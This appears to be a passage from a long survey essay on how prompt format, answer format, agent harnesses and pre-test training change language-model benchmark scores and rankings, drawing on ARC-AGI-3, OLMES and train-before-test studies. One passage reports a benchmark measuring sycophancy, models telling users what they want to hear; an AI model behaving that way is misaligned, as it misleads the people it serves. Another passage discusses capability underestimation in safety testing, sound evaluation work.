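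Other results in the paper fit this explanation. When Lee and colleagues trained the classifier on labels that people assigned by grammatical rules, which have nothing to do with the position of the answer, it lost 6.2 points on PIQA instead of gaining. On SocialIQA, a benchmark outside the training data, the classifier trained on the models' own labels gained less than a tenth of a point. With labels pooled from three other models, Mistral Nemo Instruct fell to 54.9% on WinoGrande, below its score in either format alone. That could happen if Mistral favours a different letter from the models that supplied the labels. Only a rerun without the index can settle this, and until then the gains are poor evidence for choosing a format per question. The problem doesn't affect the scores for the two separate formats, which don't involve the classifier.

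### Finnish models and a less regular pattern

In Lee and colleagues' averages, the better format depends mostly on the benchmark. Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues (2025), in *FIN-bench-v2*, found more variation between models. They built a set of Finnish benchmarks with both formats and five prompt wordings for each, and tested four instruction-tuned models. Google's Gemma 3 27B did better when it saw the options, as earlier work had suggested instruction-tuned models would. It scored 0.57 with cloze and 0.70 with letters on the Finnish ARC-Challenge. But Poro 34B Chat, a model built for Finnish, scored 0.87 with cloze and only 0.53 with letters on a test of analogies. Giving every instruction-tuned model letters would have badly underrated Poro.

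On GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag, all four models scored above 0.60 with cloze but close to chance with letters. One demonstration raised the letter scores of three models to match or exceed their cloze scores, while Poro 34B Chat stayed near chance. The near-chance letter scores without demonstrations therefore also occur in larger, instruction-tuned models and in another language.

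A demonstration can also lower a model's score. On a Finnish reading test in which the models write out their answers, Llama Poro 2 70B led without demonstrations, with an F1 of 0.31 against 0.29 for Gemma and 0.25 for Llama 4 Scout. With one demonstration, Gemma and Scout rose to about 0.59 and Poro 2 fell to 0.16. Kytöniemi and colleagues attribute the low first scores of Gemma and Scout to difficulty with the answer format. If each model keeps its better result, Gemma and Scout lead clearly, and Poro 2 is scored at 0.31 instead of 0.16.

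### Agents and the software around them

Current models often work as agents that take many steps, and software called a harness controls what they see at each step. Changing the harness changes what the model receives, so it raises the same question as changing the format. The main test case has become ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation (unrelated to ARC-Challenge). The agent gets no instructions and must work out the rules by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

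The dispute began in July 2026, when OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history became long. The model therefore had to work out each game again at every turn. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, as it does in its own products. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

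A few days earlier, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) had reported a record 30.2% for Anthropic's model. These figures don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was the better player. The adapted run shows that 13.3% understated Sol's ability, but it doesn't show how much Opus 5 would have gained from similar help. The sets of games also differed. Opus 5 earned its score on the semi-private set, where Sol had scored 7.8% with the official harness.

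Claude models could gain from a different harness. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It has a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against past moves and use it to plan. With this harness, a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 99.0% on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4%.

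ARC Prize now reports results from two setups, which it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as ways to answer different questions. The Standard harness gives all models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations, using features that the model's developer designed for it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

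Extra computation doesn't explain Astra's higher score in the adapted setup. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% in that setup, at a cost of about $23,500. With the setting at maximum, it scored only 62.7% in the Standard setup, at a cost of about $26,100.

By early December, several leading models had results under both setups. The Standard scores below come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's annual results, and the adapted scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The *Results* table doesn't list the setup for each entry, but Fable's 97.7% is so far above its Standard score that it almost certainly comes from an adapted run.

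| Model | Standard (%) | Adapted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

Fable leads Astra by 11 points under the common setup but trails it by 2 when each model has an adapted setup. Comparing Astra's adapted score with Fable's 81.2% under the common setup would have given Astra a 19-point lead, nearly all of it due to the harness. The adapted scores are so close to the maximum that they barely separate the models, but they show that all three can play these games well, which nobody could have inferred from Gemini's 49.8%.

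### Why success and failure count differently

In Lee and colleagues' test, Mistral-Small-24B-Base scored 25.2% on HellaSwag with letters and 81.0% with cloze. The cloze score shows that the model can tell a sensible ending from an absurd one, because guessing would not get 81% of 10,000 four-way questions right. The letter score is at chance and would suggest the opposite if taken alone, but no letter score, however low, could cancel the evidence from cloze.

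A model needs only one format to demonstrate an ability. Its best score over the formats tried is a lower bound on what it can do, apart from luck, because an untried format might bring out more. A lower bound is enough to show that a model has an ability, but showing that it lacks one would require an upper bound, which no finite list of formats can provide. Failure in one format is therefore weak evidence that the ability is absent, though its absence becomes more likely after many varied attempts have failed.

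In safety testing, underestimating a model's ability can do more harm than overestimating it. If a test underestimates a model's ability to help someone break into a computer network, the developer may release the model without safeguards. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's official ARC-AGI-3 score was 7.8%, while Zeng and colleagues reported 95.4% for the same model on the public games. If the games had tested a dangerous skill, the official score would have been falsely reassuring. Testers should therefore try other formats before treating a failure as evidence of safety, especially when the score is near chance or the model's answers are unreadable.

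An above-chance score shows that a model can find the right answers to a test's items, but the evaluator still has to check that it does so using the ability being tested. Lee and colleagues cite several studies in which models scored misleadingly well after researchers removed part or all of the question. A high cloze score on HellaSwag might partly reflect a preference for fluent endings over clumsy ones, with little grasp of the scene. Kytöniemi and colleagues add that large models may have seen the test questions in training.

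The asymmetry also limits what best-format scores can show about rankings. If model A's best score is 80% and model B's is 70%, both scores are lower bounds on ability, and B's ceiling may still be higher than A's. To rank A above B on ability, an evaluator has to assume that the search for a good format came about equally close to each model's ceiling.

### The objection from unequal effort

That assumption can be challenged. A company knows its own model well and has an incentive to search for a flattering setup, while its competitors' models get the default. The ranking may then reflect how much each model was tuned. ARC Prize made a version of this argument in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation replied to OpenAI that a standardised approach without provider-specific settings ensures fair comparisons.

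Defenders of adapted formats can reply that a common setup may still favor some models. The same article describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked features available with Claude. A harness that deletes a model's reasoning also does the most harm to models trained to rely on it. Even though the evaluator spends the same effort on every model, some then perform further below their best than others.

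Much of the objection disappears if the evaluator searches for each model's format in the same way, instead of giving every model the same format. OLMES does this on a small scale by giving every model the same two formats and the same rule for choosing between them. With more formats, the evaluator can give each model the same number of trials, choose its format on practice questions and score it on fresh ones. An automatic method such as soft-prompt tuning, which adjusts a numerical prompt to each model by a fixed procedure, would also reduce the role of human skill. None of this works if only the developer can access the settings that matter, as with features for preserving hidden reasoning. In that case the evaluator can at least invite every developer to supply a setup and publish the score from the common setup next to the score from the adapted one, as ARC Prize now does.

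Equal effort does not settle how much help a format may give. Preserving a model's own reasoning lets it use what it has already worked out. The software of Zeng and colleagues gives more help, because it prescribes a method for solving this particular kind of game. ARC Prize makes a similar distinction about another harness, in which Astra could write and run code, and attributes the result to the model and its tools combined. Such a score is valid evidence of what someone could achieve with the model, but attributing it to the model alone is harder to justify than it is for a score from the cloze format, which supplies no part of the answer.

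## The case for one fixed formulation

When each model gets its own formulation, evaluators have to judge how much of a score is due to the model and how much to the people who adapted the test. They can avoid this by choosing one formulation in advance and using it for every model.

### The same test for everyone

*ARC Prize Verified*, the testing policy behind the ARC Prize Foundation's leaderboards, commits the foundation to using the same procedure for every test-taker, human or AI, so that nobody benefits from extra information, context or strategy. When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it gave every model the same system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a task) and allowed no custom harness. The Decoder reported that its stated aim was to measure the intelligence of the model, not that of the people who build a system around it. In tests with Duke University, Claude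 Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which it had a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. A score from an adapted setup may therefore be a poor predictor of performance on the next task.

Other evaluators follow similar rules. Epoch AI, a research institute, leaves the system prompt empty for all models. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis promises identical conditions and consistent prompting in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, but it has to make exceptions. It sets the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to 0 for ordinary models and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends another value. In a test on long PDF documents, models that accept images receive the pages as both pictures and text, while the others receive only text.

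A fixed formulation also makes it harder for an evaluator to favour a model. Suppose two models are equally good, and chance decides which of them leads under any one formulation. If the company that made one of them tries five formulations and the outcomes are independent, the probability that its model leads in at least one is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 97%. With one formulation chosen before the test, the probability is 50%. An evaluator who chooses the formulation after seeing the results can favour a model as easily as the company can.

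The last advantage of a single formulation is that it requires less testing. Each added formulation means another round of tests for every model, and the rounds can be long, as with TimeSET's NLI statements. If a quick formulation ranks the models in the same order as a slow one, the evaluator can drop the slow one.

### Cheap substitutes for long answers

Hangya and colleagues tested that idea for developers who want to check a model repeatedly during training. Tests with free-text answers are slow because the model runs once for every token it writes. They recast four such benchmarks: GSM8K (mathematical word problems), TriviaQA (general knowledge), SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and an extended HumanEval (programming in six languages).

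One new version used multiple choice in the cloze format, which takes one model run per option. The other dropped the wrong options and measured only the probability the model assigns to the right answer, which takes a single run. Its benchmark score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities.

Most of the benchmarks had no wrong options, so Hangya and colleagues had to supply them. For the question of which European country first abolished capital punishment (Norway, according to TriviaQA), they drew random options from other questions, such as "Chicago Bears" and "Ballet". They also had a language model write plausible ones, such as Germany and Italy. For code, the plausible option was a buggy version of the correct program.

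They followed eight open base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters through training, at up to nine or ten points each. A base model has only learned to continue text. To rank the models, they averaged each one's scores over its whole training run, so the rankings don't describe the finished models. The table shows how much faster multiple choice was than free text, and Spearman's rho between the free-text ranking and the ranking from each cheap version:

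| Benchmark | Speed-up from multiple choice | Rho, plausible wrong options | Rho, random wrong options | Rho, right answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.1 times | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| TriviaQA | 13.4 times | 0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 5.5 times | not tested | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| HumanEval | 130.6 times | 0.70 | 0.67 | −0.43 |

Hangya and colleagues report that evaluation time fell by a factor of more than 35 on average. Nearly all of that reduction comes from code, where the time fell from almost two hours to under a minute. The other three benchmarks average a sevenfold reduction. Multiple choice also reproduced the ranking least well on code. The 0.70 for code is an average over programming languages, with values ranging from 0.90 for Java to 0.20 for Python.

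The correlations also seem to be based on five models, not eight. Hangya and colleagues report a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, of 0.04 for a rho of 0.90. The usual formula gives 0.04 for five models but 0.002 for eight. The rho of 0.80 also suggests five, since eight models without ties can produce 0.79 or 0.81 but nothing in between. The paper doesn't state which five models these are. With five models, a rho of 0.90 means that exactly one pair of neighbours in the ranking swapped places, and that pair could be the top two.

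### Why the right answer alone can mislead

The version with only the right answer gave all models the same test and cost the least, yet on TriviaQA it ranked them almost backwards. An example with invented probabilities shows how this can happen:

| Model | Norway | Germany | Italy | Poland | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Norway |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Germany |

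Model A assigns more probability to the right answer, "Norway", than to any wrong one, while model B assigns the most to a wrong answer. But B assigns more probability to "Norway" than A does, so B gets the higher score. A might assign little probability to all four names because it tends to answer in full sentences, while B tends to give a bare name. The probability of the right answer depends partly on whether the model has learned the fact and partly on how it tends to phrase answers. Comparing the right answer with wrong ones of the same form removes much of the effect of phrasing.

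This may explain the result on TriviaQA, where the probability of the right answers fell as training went on, but Hangya and colleagues leave the cause open. On GSM8K, where the version did well, the scored answer includes the steps of the calculation. When they scored only the final number, rho fell from 0.90 to 0.50. On HumanEval, the same method gave a rho of 1.00 for Python but between −0.60 and −0.90 for the other five languages, so an evaluator who had checked it only on Python would have wrongly trusted it for the rest.

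### Evidence that the order usually holds

Results from current commercial systems provide better support for a fixed formulation. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots about the day's news, with web search switched on. To check their multiple-choice format, they asked one day's questions again without the options, which gave 850 pairs of answers. Average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%, but the ranking of the six chatbots stayed the same, whichever of three AI graders marked the free-form answers.

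Gemini 3 Pro lost 11 points and GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model, lost 22. This interaction between model and formulation hurt the weaker model more, so it widened the gap instead of reversing the order. The wide range of ability also helped preserve the order, with accuracy running from 69.0% to 95.6% in the two-week main study. But the top two chatbots were only 0.6 points apart, about one question in a day's set of 150, so their order could easily differ on another day.

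*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) reports stable rankings on a different kind of task. Its benchmark has 62,899 machine-written documents with labels from the Library of Congress. Most of the 24 models tested are embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that other software can sort or search. The best score fell from 0.89 when models sorted documents into 21 subjects to 0.26 when they sorted them into 133 genres and forms. The two rankings still had a rho of 0.815, with an interval from 0.58 to 0.94 when Bommarito resampled the models. An early run with nine small models gave a rho of only 0.450.

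This result shows only that a ranking can stay the same despite a large change in difficulty within one formulation, because both tasks require a label and differ just in the set of labels. The order is less stable across the benchmark's different formulations. Qwen3-Embedding came second at classifying documents by subject but first at retrieving them by subject. RoBERTa came 24th of 25 at classifying documents by genre category but first at retrieving them by the same categories.

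*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested how much prompt wording matters. Fifteen models summarised 850 EU legal documents under three prompts: a generic one, the benchmark's usual one, and one that asked for four specific sections. A typical model's score varied by 0.034 across the prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. The strong and weak groups of models remained separate under all three prompts.

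Within those groups the order was less stable. Kendall's tau between the prompts averaged 0.683, so on average about 17 of the 105 pairs of models switched order, and some models moved as many as seven places. Most of the movement was in the crowded middle of the ranking. Fifteen models spread over 0.242 are 0.017 apart on average, so a shift of 0.034 is enough to move a model past two neighbours if their scores don't change. But part of the shift was common to all the models, since more specific prompts generally raised scores.

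The experiment supports using one wording within a formulation, at least for sorting models into broad groups. The models only summarised the documents and didn't answer questions about them. The prompt with four sections comes closest to a different task, because it asks for a more structured answer.

### A high correlation with a different winner

Even a correlation of about 0.8 between two formulations leaves room for a large change at the top. Suppose ten models finish as follows:

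| Model | Rank under formulation 1 | Rank under formulation 2 | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 25 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| F | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| G to J | 7 to 10 | 7 to 10 | 0 |

The squared rank differences add up to 30, so rho is 1 − (6 × 30)/(10 × 99), or 0.82. Forty of the 45 pairs of models keep their order. But all five reversals involve A, so someone who chooses the top model under formulation 1 gets the sixth-best model under formulation 2.

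Changes at the top also occur in real rankings with high correlations. Dalerci and colleagues ranked 39 models on all their datasets and again on the public ones alone. For summarisation, rho between the two rankings was 0.914, but they shared only seven of their top ten models. For question answering, rho was 0.877 and they shared six. These differences came from the choice of texts, not the formulation, but in either case the top models can change despite a high rho.

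Choosing a model under the wrong formulation can lower the score a little or a lot. In Bommarito's results, a library that chose Qwen3-Embedding because it led at subject retrieval, and then used it for subject classification, would score 0.882, close to the best available score of 0.889. A library that chose RoBERTa because it led at category retrieval, and then used it for category classification, would score 0.614, far below the best available score of 0.799. An evaluator who reports a rank correlation should therefore also report how far the winner under one formulation falls short of the best score under the other.

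### Similar and distant formulations

Agreement between two similar formulations is weak evidence about a third that differs more. The cloze versions of Hangya and colleagues depend on which answer text the model gives the highest probability, and in a way free text does too. Two wordings of a request for a summary are even more similar. Choosing from a list and composing an answer can differ much more.

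*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) compared these two formulations for models that answer questions about images. Tau between the rankings was 0.09, 0.52 and 0.67 on three datasets. Assuming no ties, this means that nearly half of all model pairs switched order on the first dataset, about a quarter on the second and about a sixth on the third. In another test, each model saw its own free answer before it chose an option. This raised accuracy for most models but did not consistently restore the ranking from free answers, so the need to find an answer does not seem to be the only difference between the two formulations.

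The size of the format effect can vary widely between models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) gave five models a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, once as multiple choice and once with free answers. The two scores differed by 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 and 32.9 points for an Opus model from Anthropic. Changing the format therefore moves one of these models 30 points relative to the other, which would reverse any smaller lead. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the models spanned 6.7 points with multiple choice but only 2.5 with free answers, so the choice of a fixed format also affects how far apart models appear. Some of these effects may come from the grading, because a rule marked the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge marked the free ones.

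The news study and the image study used the same two formulations and reached opposite results, so an evaluator can't assume that a fixed formulation either preserves or changes the order of models on multiple-choice tasks in general. To justify a fixed formulation by claiming that it preserves the order, the evaluator needs evidence from the same kind of task and from models about as close to each other in ability as the ones being tested.

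### Decisions that one formulation can support

One formulation is enough when it matches the intended use. A ministry that wants summaries of legal documents should test models on writing them, and a different ranking on yes/no questions about the documents would not affect its choice. This test also reveals failures that would matter in practice. If the ministry later wants a system that answers citizens' questions, it will need another test.

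A single formulation can also be enough to discard weak models. In the main study by Suzgun and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini was 16 points behind the next chatbot, and removing the answer options lowered its score the most, so one format was enough to rule it out. The shortlist should be generous, however. In MÖVE, keeping only the top ten models at question answering on the public data would have excluded four of the ten that led on the full data.

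Developers can rely on a fixed formulation most safely when they follow a single model through training, because they don't need to compare it with any other. Hangya and colleagues measured how closely a model's scores on multiple choice with random wrong options followed its free-text scores over its training run. The average Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, was between 0.71 and 0.87 on the four benchmarks. They also tried BoolQ, a separate set of yes/no questions, as a substitute for SQuAD. It tracked each model's progress fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79, but was useless for comparing models, since the rho between the model rankings was −0.30.

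They still advise against dropping free-text tests entirely. Given three earlier results in both formats, a linear prediction from the latest multiple-choice score came within 5.4 points of the free-text score on every benchmark, so occasional free-text tests are enough to keep the multiple-choice scores calibrated.

A fixed formulation is less reliable for judging how a new kind of training has changed a model, as the reversal between T5 and Flan-T5 showed. Such training can change both how well a model handles the form of a question and how well it does the task, and giving the model the same test before and after the training does not separate these two effects.

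## The case for training every model on the format first

Supporters of the fourth position try to separate a model's ability from its practice with a test by giving every model the same practice beforehand. Models differ in task familiarity, which is how much their training has prepared them for the form of a test, as opposed to its substance. For example, one model may have seen many multiple-choice questions in training and another almost none. A fixed formulation leaves that difference in the ranking, and letting each model use its best format helps only models that already handle one of the formats well.

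### Familiar tasks and leaked answers

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training. For example, Qwen's developers mixed instruction data into the first stage of training, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their training text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly based on how trial versions did on benchmarks.

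A model that trains on the test task practises the same kind of question, possibly without seeing any from the test. This differs from leaked test data, where the model has seen the test questions and may remember the answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where the altitude favoured runners who had trained high up. The organisers let everyone train at altitude rather than banning it. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) takes a stricter view, treating deliberate training on benchmark datasets as manipulation of the leaderboard.

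Writing new test questions prevents leaks, but models trained on similar data still have an advantage. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) found that this advantage persisted in time-series forecasting models even when the test data was newer than any of the models.

### Older and newer models

To measure the effect of familiarity, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split them at November 2023, around when developers' reports began to mention practices like those above. Newer models also tend to use more computation in training, so the researchers fitted an equation that takes this into account:

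accuracy = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r* + error

*C* is the amount of computation used in training, *c* is the point on the logarithmic scale at which models start to beat chance, and *r* is the chance level. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one trained with the same amount of computation. Suppose chance is 25% and each tenfold increase in computation adds 15 points. An older model trained with 100 times the threshold amount should score 55%, and if *θ* is 7, a newer one should score 62%.

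The estimated advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards *θ* was small and not statistically significant on either benchmark. The older models gained far more from the training, and some rose more than ten points from chance level. The training also changed the rankings, moving a model 7.7 places on average and 21 at most on GSM8K, and 4.8 on average and 16 at most on MMLU.

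Newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so the researchers also created the advantage deliberately. They trained copies of the older models on the task data, and the copies outscored the originals by slightly more than newer models had outscored older ones. The gap closed when they trained the copies and the originals further on the same data. The method can therefore remove an advantage known to come from training on task data.

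### The same questions in cloze and letter format

Another experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed only the formulation. In the cloze format, newer models had no significant advantage on ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag. In the letter format, they had a large lead on the same questions, similar to their lead on MMLU. Training all the models on the multiple-choice data removed this lead. Switching MMLU to the cloze format also removed the newer models' lead there.

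Leaked questions are an unlikely explanation, because a model that remembered the answers should also have done better in the cloze format. Apparently, the newer models were better at choosing answer letters but knew no more than older models trained with the same amount of computation. The difference is a model-by-formulation interaction with an identified cause and a remedy. However, the experiment compared the averages of two groups and did not test how closely the two formats agreed in ranking individual models after training.

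### Twenty-four benchmarks and one main factor

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) generalized the remedy in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Their procedure, train-before-test, gives every model the same training on a benchmark's kind of task before comparing scores. They applied it to 61 open models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks on subjects from grammar to medicine.

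The researchers trained each model on up to 50,000 examples from each benchmark's training set, going through them five times. To save memory, they adjusted only a small set of added parameters. They tried three learning rates (how strongly each example changes the model), kept the version that did best on separate validation questions, and scored it on the test questions. This produced 1,464 trained models, one for each pairing of model and benchmark.

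Training every model on the format first raised the average Kendall's tau between the rankings on two benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. If we ignore ties, the share of model pairs that switch order between two benchmarks fell from 24% to 12%. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, a much weaker form of preparation, raised tau only to 0.61.

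The largest change was on NQ-Open, where models write short answers to factual questions. Its average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Before training, Qwen1.5-14B ranked around 50th on NQ-Open, behind Pythia-410M, which has about one thirty-fifth as many parameters. After training, Qwen1.5-14B ranked around 14th and Pythia-410M around 58th.

Zhang and colleagues then applied principal component analysis to the table of all scores. This method finds one number per model that, multiplied by a weight for each benchmark, reproduces as much of the variation in scores as possible. If these numbers explained all the variation and every weight were positive, every benchmark would rank the models identically. They explained 70% of the variation before training and 86% after, or 93% after training for the Qwen models alone. A model's number rises with the computation used to train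 it.

Zhang and colleagues found evidence that training on the format does not make the models alike. Before that training, they measured how well the base models predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. The ranking by this measure agreed well with the benchmark rankings after training, with an average tau of 0.78. For models that had already had instruction tuning, the figure was only 0.51.

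The single factor is less impressive when we consider the range of models. The largest has 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and almost any test will put a model with 14 billion parameters ahead of one with 70 million. When Zhang and colleagues grouped the models by size, the average tau between benchmarks was much lower:

| Parameters (billions) | Tau before training | Tau after training |
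|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Training improved agreement in every group, but among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks still ranked 36% of model pairs differently on average. Zhang and colleagues expected lower agreement here because size is the main difference between the models. However, people choosing a model usually compare ones of similar size, so the order they see still depends heavily on the benchmark.

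### Training without a training set

Many newer benchmarks consist only of test questions, so evaluators have to find training data elsewhere, and their choice affects the scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four public datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Because they used a single model, the result doesn't show that rankings also depend on the data, since changing the dataset could raise every model's score by the same amount.

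Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and the training makes the rewarded ones more likely. It has two stages:

1. The evaluator picks one question with a known answer. The model answers it 32 times per training step, and a program rewards the correct answers. Since the program must be able to find the answer, the model also learns the required form.
2. The evaluator gives the model the test questions without their answers. The model answers each one 32 times, and the program rewards whichever final answer is most common. If 15 attempts end in "16", ten in "8" and seven in other numbers, the 15 get the reward, whether or not 16 is right.

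The second stage depends on the first. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first stage for a small model on a clinical diagnosis test, the model learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time. Its answers then always matched the majority and earned the reward, but its accuracy was 25%.

Training on the test questions, even without the answers, could inflate scores by adapting models to those questions. To check for this, the researchers trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The models scored nearly the same on both halves, so they had not merely adapted to the questions they were trained on.

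Wang and Heckel used the method to re-examine claims that further training improves reasoning. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with variants that research groups had trained further on mathematics. In published results, the variants led by 27.07 points on average. After both stages of the method, the lead almost vanished, and the base model beat several of the variants. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on the outputs of a much stronger model, kept its advantage.

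Wang and Heckel conclude that many of the reported gains came from task familiarity, which is plausible for some models. A 3-billion-parameter base Llama model had a published score of 0.6% on MATH500 and reached 40.5% after the procedure. If the published score had reflected its mathematical ability, the model could hardly have learned so much from one labelled example and its own majority votes. Its further-trained variant had a published score of 50.0% but scored 46.3% after the procedure. The drop suggests that the published tests used a more favourable setup, so part of the gap between the two models' published scores may come from differences in testing.

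Another problem with the conclusion is that the second stage is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which is also how research groups made several of the variants. The base model may have caught up because it received similar training in reasoning. When Wang and Heckel tried the stages separately on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the second raised its MATH500 score more than the first. The first stage is mainly meant to teach the answer format, so some of the gain from the second may come from better reasoning.

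### Ten vectors and the question of substance

A lighter kind of training would leave less room for such a gain. In *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and train only a soft prompt, which consists of ten extra vectors placed in front of the question. A vector is a list of numbers, and a language model converts each piece of text into one before processing it. Training adjusts the ten vectors until the model gives answers in the right form. This takes 80 steps and about 640 examples, or roughly a minute and a half for a model with 7 billion parameters.

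In a blog post on the work, Erkan describes a base model that correctly calculated that a girl had 16 seashells, but then kept repeating the question and giving wrong answers, so the scoring program never recorded the 16. With a soft prompt, the model ended its answer in the required form and stopped.

Erkan and colleagues scored knowledge separately from whether answers followed the benchmark's format. To measure knowledge, they checked which option the model gave the highest probability, or had another language model look for the right answer anywhere in the response. During tuning, the share of answers in the right format rose to between 90% and 100%, while the knowledge score stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence that training can teach a model a test's format without teaching it the material.

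Only very light training can be assumed to teach a model the format without adding to its knowledge. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used 600,000 problems for GSM8K, about 200 million tokens, and a model could learn some mathematics from that many. Their experiment with the letter format is less open to this objection, because general multiple-choice practice also removed the gap on HellaSwag, which tests something quite different from most exam questions. They also report that models generally need a lot of training before the comparison becomes fair. An evaluator who trains the models lightly may therefore leave some less prepared than others, but heavy training may add to what the models know.

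### Developers' incentives

If evaluators will train every model, a developer has less reason to prepare its own model for a particular benchmark. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, prove a version of this claim using game theory. In their game, the evaluator first announces how much training every model will receive. Each developer then decides how much extra training on the benchmark to pay for, and its payoff is the reward for its final rank minus the cost of that extra training.

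Suppose first place is worth 100 and second place 40, and the developer of the weaker model B can overtake model A by spending 10. It does so, because moving up to first place gains it 60. A's developer responds by training more, and the two keep outspending each other until another move would cost B's developer more than 60. B's developer then stops spending. A's developer no longer needs to spend to keep its lead, so it stops too, and B's developer can again overtake at low cost. The situation therefore has no Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither developer could do better by changing only its own choice.

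If the evaluator first trains both models until most of the easy improvement is gone, overtaking A might cost 80. B's developer has no reason to try, so nobody pays for extra training and A stays ahead. Chen and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium, no developer does extra training and the models rank in order of ability. An equilibrium exists only if, for every two neighbours in the ranking, overtaking costs at least as much as the higher place is worth. Their statement that current benchmarks have no equilibrium therefore holds where the rewards are large compared with the cost of overtaking.

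The proof assumes that each model has a single level of ability, and that a more able model scores higher than a less able one after the same total training. It also assumes that returns to training diminish, that the extra training a weaker model needs to match a stronger one does not shrink as the target score rises, and that costs rise at least in proportion to the amount of training. Developers must know one another's models. Finally, the proof treats training by the developer and training by the evaluator as equivalent and adds them together, which would fail if a developer had much better training data than the evaluator.

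Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on WinoGrande, using size as a proxy for ability. Without common training, one model would need only 18 additional steps of eight examples each to overtake another. After 3,000 steps of common training, it would need 384,668. The larger number comes from extending fitted curves, so the exact figure means little, but the increase is still very large.

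Training every model on the format first does not prevent every way of gaming a leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how some companies privately tested many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, and published only the best. Choosing the best variant this way rewards luck even if every variant has had the same preparation.

### Potential and the released product

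Training models before the test makes the ranking measure how well they perform after adaptation, which Zhang and colleagues call model potential. In *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, a 2026 blog post, Zhang recommends this approach to developers who are choosing between versions of a model they will train further. Ordinary leaderboards are still better for choosing a model to use without further training.

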